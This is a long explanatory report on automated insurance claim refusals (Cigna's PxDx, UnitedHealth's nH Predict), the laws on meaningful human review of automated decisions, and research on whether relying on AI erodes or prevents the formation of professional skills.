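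Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it. Cigna therefore paid many small claims without looking at them. The cost of review had protected these patients, and PxDx removed that protection by making refusals cheap. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals and save $2.4 million a year. The saving works out at about $135 per refusal, which is probably less than a proper review would have cost.

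None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that everyone benefits when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that patients have already been treated by the time Cigna reviews their claims.

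Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case. The company said directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A few seconds may well be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but the dispute is largely about whether a doctor who does only that has made a medical decision.

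### A doctor who pushes the button

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered this question in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors actually did.

The plaintiffs said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the system. Drozd replied that the plain language of the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that lets only a licensed physician or a competent health professional deny care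 as medically unnecessary. If the doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required it to pay. The case could therefore end with an order to change the process but no finding that any particular patient should have been paid.

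The case is moving slowly. One of the three plaintiffs with surviving claims withdrew in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It gave a trial date of 30 November 2027. The remaining plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them represent everyone affected. Other patients are suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

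### What UnitedHealth's tool did and didn't decide

The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth owns. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors and wrongly stopped paying for care after hospital stays. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that only medical directors make coverage decisions.

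No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim let the plaintiffs sue for breach of contract because UnitedHealth's own plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled only on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, and left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

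The plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is easy to misread. Today's General Counsel's *UnitedHealth Faces Lawsuit Over AI Use to Deny Medicare Claims* (2025) explains that the figure refers to refusals that patients appealed. According to PBS, federal data show that insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, 1,000 refusals lead to two appeals. Even if both succeed, they are weak evidence about the other 998, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some of the 998 may also have been wrong, but not appealed because the patients were too ill.

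The other statistic comes from a Senate investigation, which found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of naviHealth's staff and policies. It also can't show whether the extra refusals were wrong or the earlier payments had been too generous.

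Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to 2017 on how it trained its staff and how it evaluated and paid the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations. She also ordered it to produce its AI review board's records on nH Predict, but not the tool's data or source code. The staff records are arguably more useful for judging human review, because a doctor could spend an hour on each case and still have little authority if her managers marked her down for departing from the prediction. The plaintiffs have not yet proved that anything like this happened.

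The case was still at the preparatory stage in September 2026. That month, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### When the doctor's note is AI-written too

Insurers have automated their side with tools such as PxDx and nH Predict, and doctors and patients can now do the same. An AI *scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and other software suggests billing codes from it. If the insurer refuses the claim, patients can draft an appeal with AI services such as Claimable and Fight Health Insurance. An insurer's software may therefore read a claim and an appeal that were both written largely by other software.

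Better notes can raise bills without anyone lying. Suppose a clinic bills 40% of its visits at $130 and the rest at $90, for an average of $106. If AI notes raise the share of $130 visits to 50%, the average rises about 4%, to $110. The doctors may have been doing the extra work all along without writing it down, or the AI scribe may have added details that make simple visits look complicated. The insurer sees the same code in both cases. It has reason to use software to challenge the more expensive codes, which would give clinics a reason to produce even fuller notes.

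A system like PxDx is especially vulnerable to this because its answer depends on whether two codes match. Software that learned which diagnoses the insurer accepts for a test could suggest one of them whenever the note gave some support for it. An honest doctor would reject a suggested diagnosis that didn't fit, but only if she read it.

Easier appeals could also reduce what an insurer saves by refusing claims. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, or 890 of the 17,800 refusals for the nerve test. If AI letters raised that rate to 50%, Cigna would receive 8,900 appeals. If each cost $200 to review and half succeeded, the reviews would cost about $1.8 million and the successful claims another $0.6 million, using up almost all of the $2.4 million saving. The appeal rate, review cost and success rate are assumptions, but they show how far the original policy depended on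 patients not appealing. Cigna could then go back to paying for the test or have software read the appeals.

More appeals might correct many wrong refusals. ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress who questioned Cigna about PxDx, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refusals of prior authorisation (approval before treatment). She suggested that if Cigna's commercial plans were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. But like the 90% figure, this rate may not apply to the additional appeals, because people who would appeal only with AI may have weaker cases.

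The US government is testing automated review in Medicare. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, meet Medicare's rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, says that licensed clinicians make the final decision on every refusal. It also pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. The clinicians may review each case thoroughly, but the agency's assurance is only about who makes the decision, and Cigna could have said much the same about PxDx. Outsiders would learn more from how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

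### Objections by chatbot, summaries by government

Public consultations can become AI-to-AI exchanges in much the same way. In Britain, the service Objector offers residents AI-written objections to planning applications. The UK government has developed Consult, a tool that finds the main themes in consultation responses and sorts the responses by theme. The government tested it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the results closely matched those of officials. Consult was not built for planning objections, but people can just as easily use a chatbot to write the consultation responses it sorts.

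The number of responses matters less in planning than in hiring. A planning authority has to consider whether an objection raises a relevant point, and repeating that point in a hundred letters doesn't strengthen the case for refusing permission. A tool that groups near-identical letters could therefore save officials a lot of time with little harm to anyone. The danger is that the grouping will hide a detail that appears in only one letter. Suppose one resident writes that the lane beside a proposed estate floods each February and cuts off the only route to a care home. The summary "43 respondents raised drainage" would count her letter correctly but omit the threat to the care home's access.

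English courts have required public bodies to take consultation results conscientiously into account since *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures. Officials have always summarised responses for ministers and councillors, so reading a summary can't be unlawful in itself. But a councillor can't conscientiously consider a flooded lane that the summary leaves out. In the Scottish test, the tool's themes closely matched the officials' themes, which is only moderately reassuring because a tool could identify every common theme and still omit the one letter that should have changed the decision.

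### Applying the law to 1.2 seconds

Several newer laws are meant to distinguish a real human decision from a nominal one. Some apply only in Europe and some only in California, and they cover different kinds of decision. The table shows how each rule would treat an insurer that did what the plaintiffs in the PxDx case allege, in a place where that rule applies.

| Rule | What it asks | A refusal signed after 1.2 seconds |
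|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did automated processing alone produce a significant decision? | Probably yes, as the signature adds nothing |
| SCHUFA judgment (2023) | Did the decision draw strongly on an automated score? | Probably yes, if a flag counts as a score |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Did a person have meaningful involvement? | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can people understand the system's output and override it? | Doubtful, and the Act may not apply |
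| California health-insurance law | Did a licensed, competent professional decide? | No |
| California privacy regulations | Did a person with authority analyse the output and other relevant information? | No, but they may exempt the data |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Guidance that European regulators finalised in 2018 requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An insurer therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a doctor click to approve automated decisions.

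An insurer that fails this test may still be acting within the law, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the insurer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for health data, which most medical claims contain.

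In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 22 can apply to a credit score as well as to the lending decision that follows. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise neither company could properly answer the applicant, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

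For PxDx, this reasoning would shift attention from the doctor's 1.2-second review to the flag. A doctor who took a full minute might still be drawing strongly on the flag if she almost never departed from it. But the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and frequent agreement doesn't prove strong reliance. SCHUFA and the lender were also separate companies, so a later court would have to decide how far the reasoning applies to two stages inside one insurer.

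Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxes the old restrictions, so in many cases an employer may now let software reject applicants without human review if it tells them about the decision and lets them contest it and have a person intervene. Decisions that use health data remain more tightly restricted, so an insurer like Cigna would gain less from the change in Britain.

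This trade seems reasonable in principle, because an employer that can automate openly has less need to pretend that a person decided. The trade's value depends on how the employer handles requests for human review, since an applicant is no better off if the reviewer spends 1.2 seconds on her complaint.

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns how developers design a system. They must build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A screen that prompts a doctor to approve 50 refusals in one click would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.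 But experiments on automation bias suggest that people who know about it can still follow wrong advice, so awareness is a weak standard.

The Act might not cover PxDx at all. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but doesn't clearly include refusing claims. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules people have written, which fairly describes a list of matching codes. In any case, Article 14 isn't in force yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

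California has the most specific rules. The law that Drozd applied already allowed only licensed professionals to refuse care on medical grounds. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, also requires an insurer's AI or algorithm to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and bars it from refusing care on medical grounds itself. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes the act as part of a wider effort to curb AI-driven refusals. A doctor who never opens the patient's file can't supply the history and circumstances that the algorithm lacks, so the system in the plaintiffs' account would violate the new law more clearly than the old one.

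California's privacy regulations come closest to a working definition of meaningful review. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027, and these cover hiring, pay and dismissal, among other things. Suppose the haulage firm had a depot in the state and used software to list drivers for dismissal. A manager who read each driver's record and could strike names off would count as involved. If he only signed the list, the firm would have to warn the drivers in advance, explain how the software was used and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person. The regulations may not apply to a health insurer's claims, because they exempt much medical data that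 other privacy laws cover.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments require human oversight so that people will catch an algorithm's mistakes and unfairness.
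2. This works only if people can tell when the algorithm is wrong and act on it.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The requirement therefore gives little of the protection it promises.
5. It still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to justify, and when a tool fails they can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

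He concludes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm suits the task, and that any human oversight it relies on works in practice. The public should then have a chance to approve or reject the plan.

For the third premise, Green needs only the claim that a legislator can't assume human oversight will work, and the evidence supports that claim well. The premise is too strong if it means that oversight can never work, since the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment often resisted wrong suggestions.

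The fifth premise is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule. Cigna is a private company, but its case gives the premise some support. One former executive said that colleagues had worried PxDx was in a legal grey zone, and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. The doctor's signature may have made it look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

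A good reply to Green is that requiring a reviewer gives people grounds for a challenge, even when the reviewer does nothing. Drozd allowed the case against Cigna to continue largely because the plans and California law required a doctor's review. If both had openly permitted automated refusals, he would have had no broken requirement to consider. Patients and regulators can also question a named doctor.

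However, this help came late. One plaintiff said he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, years after his claim was refused. Van Terheyden's letter had a name on it, but he got his money because an independent doctor read his record. A law could give every patient that independent reading without requiring a nominal signature. Since so few people appeal, even a good right to challenge decisions would correct only a small share of the errors unless it became much easier to use.

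Green's argument and the reply are largely compatible. A legislature can require a human decision, so that patients can sue when they don't get one, without treating the requirement as evidence that a system is safe. Gaube and colleagues suggest a suitable standard for oversight, which is that it is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A doctor's signature after 1.2 seconds might satisfy a lawyer checking that a doctor signed, but it would probably not meet that standard.

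### When the summary has already decided

Most of these rules concern what happens when someone makes the final decision, but in an AI-to-AI pipeline an earlier stage may already have settled it. Suppose the haulage recruiter starts spending ten minutes on each candidate but reads only the five-line summaries. He has the time, competence and authority to change any result. He still rejects the applicant who drew up the night rota, because her summary describes that work as "supported shift operations".

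The Cigna case has the same problem, though it is easy to overlook because of the 1.2-second reviews. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for automatic refusal lacked basic facts about the patient, such as race and gender. A director could study such a claim for ten minutes, be quite sure that the codes didn't match, and still not know whether the patient needed the test. A law setting a minimum review time would slow this process without improving it much.

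The SCHUFA judgment goes furthest towards closing the gap, because under it an earlier output can count as the decision. It fits the recruiter's ranked list well, since a ranking is close to a score. It is harder to apply to a summary, which doesn't recommend anything, so the firm can say that the recruiter formed his own opinion. Yet he may depend on the summary more than on the score, because he can disagree with a low score but has no way to notice that the summary left out a fact he didn't know.

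The AI Act may even treat the summariser more lightly, because it exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they only carry out a preparatory task and do not profile people. A developer could argue that condensing a letter is preparatory and that the ranking system does the profiling. A regulator might answer that a summary of someone's suitability for a job is already a profile. California's privacy regulations avoid some of this argument by requiring the reviewer to analyse other relevant information as well as the system's output. The recruiter would probably fail that test if he never opened the letters, though he might reply that he had no reason to think they contained anything more.

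A court could ask whether the decision would probably have been different if the reviewer had seen the original. If the recruiter would have rung the applicant after reading about the rota, the summary decided her case, however long he spent on it. Summaries that made no difference to the decision would pass this test. Applying it to six hundred applications would take a lot of work, but a court usually has to consider only the cases of people who complain.

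Those people still have to find out what happened. Three of the six original plaintiffs against Cigna lost their claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that the system had handled their cases. Cigna's medical officer stated that PxDx refusals come with a particular letter and that the company had no such letters for these patients, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The applicant would have even less evidence, because her refusal came without a score or a reason and need not have mentioned a summary.

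## How skills are lost, and how some are never formed

Laws on human review usually require a competent reviewer. The haulage recruiter became competent by reading thousands of applications, and software now does most of that reading. He may slowly lose that competence, and his younger colleague may never develop it. Experiments suggest that people learn less when they let AI do their work, although some ways of using it seem to do little harm or even help. The evidence that experienced people lose their skills is weaker.

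### Three meanings of one word

People use "deskilling" for three different changes, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Change | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A person loses an ability | The recruiter can no longer spot an odd but promising career | Test the same people without AI, before and after they start using it |
| A newcomer never gains an ability | His colleague has only ever worked from ranked lists | Compare newcomers who trained with AI and without it |
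| A job comes to need less of an ability | The firm starts hiring people with no experience of judging applications | Look at job requirements, training and pay |

Harry Braverman popularised the economic sense of "deskilling", in which a job comes to need less skill. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that employers were using technology to degrade skilled work.

A job can come to need less skill without the people who do it becoming less skilled. Losing a skill can also be harmless if the job no longer requires it. Accountants may well be slower at long division than they used to be, and this matters to few of their clients. But a firm that relies on someone to catch its software's mistakes still needs that person's skill, even if the job advertisement no longer mentions it.

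### A model of practice

A simple model shows how loss and missed learning are related:

next year's skill = (1 − *d*) × this year's skill + *g* × share of work done unaided

Here *d* is the share of a person's skill that fades each year, and *g* is the amount that a year of unaided work adds. Suppose both are 0.1. An expert with a skill of 1 who does all the work unaided loses 0.1 a year and regains 0.1, so the skill stays at 1. If AI takes over four-fifths of the work, the expert still loses 0.1 in the first year but regains only 0.02.

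| Skill after | Expert, all work unaided | Expert, a fifth unaided | Newcomer, all work unaided | Newcomer, a fifth unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 10 years | 1 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

Both people who use AI eventually approach a skill of 0.2. After five years, each has about 0.33 less skill than they would have had without AI. But the expert still has two-thirds of the original skill, while the newcomer has only a fifth of what she would have had. A firm that tests its senior staff could therefore see little wrong for years while its junior staff learn almost nothing.

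These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *d* or *g* for recruiters, and the values surely differ between skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hands-on flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Judging a job application is more like those mental tasks. However, a single test can't show how well the same pilots would have done years earlier.

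The model also assumes that work done with AI teaches people nothing, which is often wrong. A third term allows for it:

\+ *h* × share of work done with AI

If *h* is 0.05, so that aided work teaches half as much as unaided work, the expert's skill settles at 0.6 instead of 0.2. If *h* equals *g*, AI makes no difference to skill, and if *h* is larger than *g*, people learn more with AI than without it. Most experiments on AI and learning in effect test how large *h* is.

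### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

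Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies they did before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The effect on patients is less clear. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers before AI arrived and eight afterwards. If they did start to miss growths, most of these were probably less serious.

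It's also unclear whether AI caused the drop, because the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for doctors' fatigue.

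The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than they found without AI in the same months but less than before AI arrived, though this second difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits, because the doctors in them did worse than usual without it. But if AI normally helps, and the only problem was that doctors had come to depend on it, we would expect them to find adenomas more often with AI than they did before it arrived. Perhaps doctors searched less carefully even with the AI on, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

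The drop was also very fast. If detection rates tracked skill in the simple model, a fall of about a fifth in three months would require *d* to be about 0.6 a year, even if the doctors had stopped unaided work completely. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Osmani asks whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill so quickly or had just changed their habits. A doctor used to seeing a marker around each growth may search less actively when there are no markers. That is closer to automation complacency than to deskilling. It could harm patients just as much, but it should be easier to reverse.

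A Norwegian study supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

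| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they first used it, and the results are precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely on this measure. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary.

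The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian figures leave out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so they would not show a drop in detection that affected only those polyps. The less experienced doctors' results are also hard to interpret as evidence about learning. Without AI, they might have improved over the roughly 17 months that passed on average between their first and last phases. There was no comparison group, so a flat result could mean that they learned more slowly with AI. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may have had little left to gain.

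*Augmentation or erosion?* calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish one. That seems about right. The review also describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the AI on might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for a gain of that size, provided its doctors still notice the growths the AI misses.

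### Learning something new with AI

Researchers can study newcomers more easily than experts, because an experiment on learning can take an afternoon. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

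The developers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was in debugging, or working out why code fails, which reviewers need to be able to do to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

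Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the developers into six patterns of use. Those who handed over the whole task finished in about 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who let the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took about 24 minutes and scored 86%. The groups were very small, averaging about four people each, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions about the code may have done well on the quiz anyway.

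More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new only to this library. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when they work just outside their own field. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged them to delegate. Participants took the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show what they would have remembered a month later.

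A larger set of experiments found a similar effect with fractions. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people twelve problems to solve, either with GPT-5 or alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped nearly twice as many.

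Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The final sample therefore included weak participants only in the AI group. A second experiment with 667 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

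| How people in the second experiment worked | Unaided problems solved |
|---|---|
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had AI but said they didn't use it | 89% |
| Had no AI | 77% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI, while those who took the answers did much worse. But the 89% shows that the rows contained different kinds of people, since having a chatbot without using it is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions. People in each row had scored similarly on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and may not have separated strong participants from average ones.

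People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments don't show that anyone lost skills. The group without AI got more practice, and the AI group may have put in less effort once the AI was removed, especially since pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues worry that giving up sooner could harm learning over time, because people who persist with hard problems tend to learn more, but their experiments were too short to test this.

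Liu and colleagues describe a more realistic case from school mathematics, a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A tutor version that guided students towards an answer partly prevented the harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Barcaui (2025) in which university students who had used AI for coursework still did worse some time later.

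Evidence from brain scans is harder to interpret. In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), people who wrote essays with AI showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as early evidence of cognitive harm, while Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. A more basic objection is that weaker connectivity during a task doesn't prove a lasting loss of ability, just as a forklift driver's low muscle activity doesn't prove that the driver has become weaker. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to take the AI away and test how well people write over a longer period.

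### Choosing to lean on AI

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to rely on AI, and price and convenience affect the choice. An employer who puts an AI button beside every task, for example, makes it easier to ask for help. In the puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants used AI more when asking cost less, and those who asked did worse than those who didn't once the AI was removed. This difference may partly be because people who found the puzzles difficult were more likely to ask.

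The people with most reason to keep a skill may use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in users' records that AI was doing their practice for them. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users listed as competitors in two elite contests, which the study treated as tests without AI. Among recent users who had reached one of these contests, those whose records had shifted most towards a pattern suggesting AI use did better in the contest.

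One explanation is that a contest without AI filters out people who never learned to solve the problems themselves. Those who remain had used AI to support their practice, although their records look much like those of people who had used it to replace practice. If so, a manager can't tell from two employees' AI-assisted work which of them is learning. This kind of data can't prove that the contests had this effect, because elite competitors also differ from other users in talent and ambition.

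### When AI passes skills on

The best-known contrary case comes from customer support, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents who received suggested replies from an AI system while chatting with customers. Shen and Tamkin report that AI raised the number of problems agents resolved by 15% on average, and that less experienced workers gained most. When the system was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, which means *h* was well above zero.

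Other workers did not keep the gains they made with AI. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's work on short writing tasks, such as performance reviews, but did not help them on later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same among consultants without technical training who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

Differences between the jobs may explain these results. A support agent repeatedly handles similar problems, sees each suggested reply before sending it, and finds out within minutes whether it helped. People learn more easily from examples they already mostly understand, but the consultants were doing technical work they could not do without AI, so they may have had no basis for judging what it produced.

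The haulage recruiter's younger colleague is in a worse position than either. She sees a ranking without the letters behind it, whereas the support agent at least sees good answers to the customer's question. She also rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. She could rank a few applications herself and compare her list with the software's, but this would teach her to agree with the software rather than to judge people well.

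She could learn more from summaries that quoted each applicant's own account of the night rota and explained why it mattered, because they would give her examples of what an experienced recruiter looks for. The results for the tutor in the mathematics trial suggest that design can make a real difference. But developers of hiring software mainly sell speed, and a summary that makes its reader stop and think takes longer to read.

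### Who pays for a beginner

Even a firm that knows its juniors are learning less may have good financial reasons to keep using AI. Before AI, junior recruiters learned the trade by reading routine applications. This training cost the firm little because the firm needed that work done anyway. Once software does the work, the firm has to pay for the training separately.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm saves £15,000 by replacing a junior's routine work with software. Doing that work would have made her £20,000 more productive over her career, but half of juniors leave before the firm benefits, so the firm expects to get only £10,000 of this. Automating therefore gains the firm £5,000 on average, but the economy as a whole loses £20,000 of future value to save £15,000. The rest of the benefit would have gone to the junior and her later employers. Economists call this an *externality*,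 a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision.

The junior could in principle solve the problem by accepting lower pay while she learns. In this example, she would need to give up at least £5,000, which may be less than her share of the benefit. But many beginners can't afford that, and minimum wage law may forbid it. She may also doubt that employers will still value the skill in ten years.

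That doubt is reasonable. The £20,000 assumes that future firms will need people who can judge applications without AI, which is the weakest point of the argument. If software becomes much better at this, the skill may be worth only £5,000, and the firm would be right to stop teaching it. But experts could instead become more valuable as they become scarce. Pay also doesn't reflect all of the benefit. The applicant who drew up the night rota would gain if a trained recruiter noticed her experience, but she can't pay a firm to train one.

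Two economic models describe how automation could affect skills over generations. Enrique Ide models an economy in which beginners learn by doing entry-level work alongside experts. Automating that work raises output immediately, but each new generation knows less, which can reduce long-run growth. AI that shares experts' knowledge with beginners can offset some of the loss, but it can also give them less reason to learn for themselves. The model is therefore consistent with what happened to both the support agents and the consultants.

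Acemoglu and co-authors (2026) model a community in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. When AI gives each person good enough advice, people make less effort and shared knowledge grows more slowly. Under some conditions it collapses, even though each person was right to take the advice. Something similar could happen in code review, which also spreads knowledge around a team. The model shows that such losses are possible under its assumptions, but their size depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

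### Fewer jobs for young workers?

If firms are replacing junior work with AI, fewer young people should be getting jobs in the affected occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) report that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers. However, they find no widespread displacement of workers in general.

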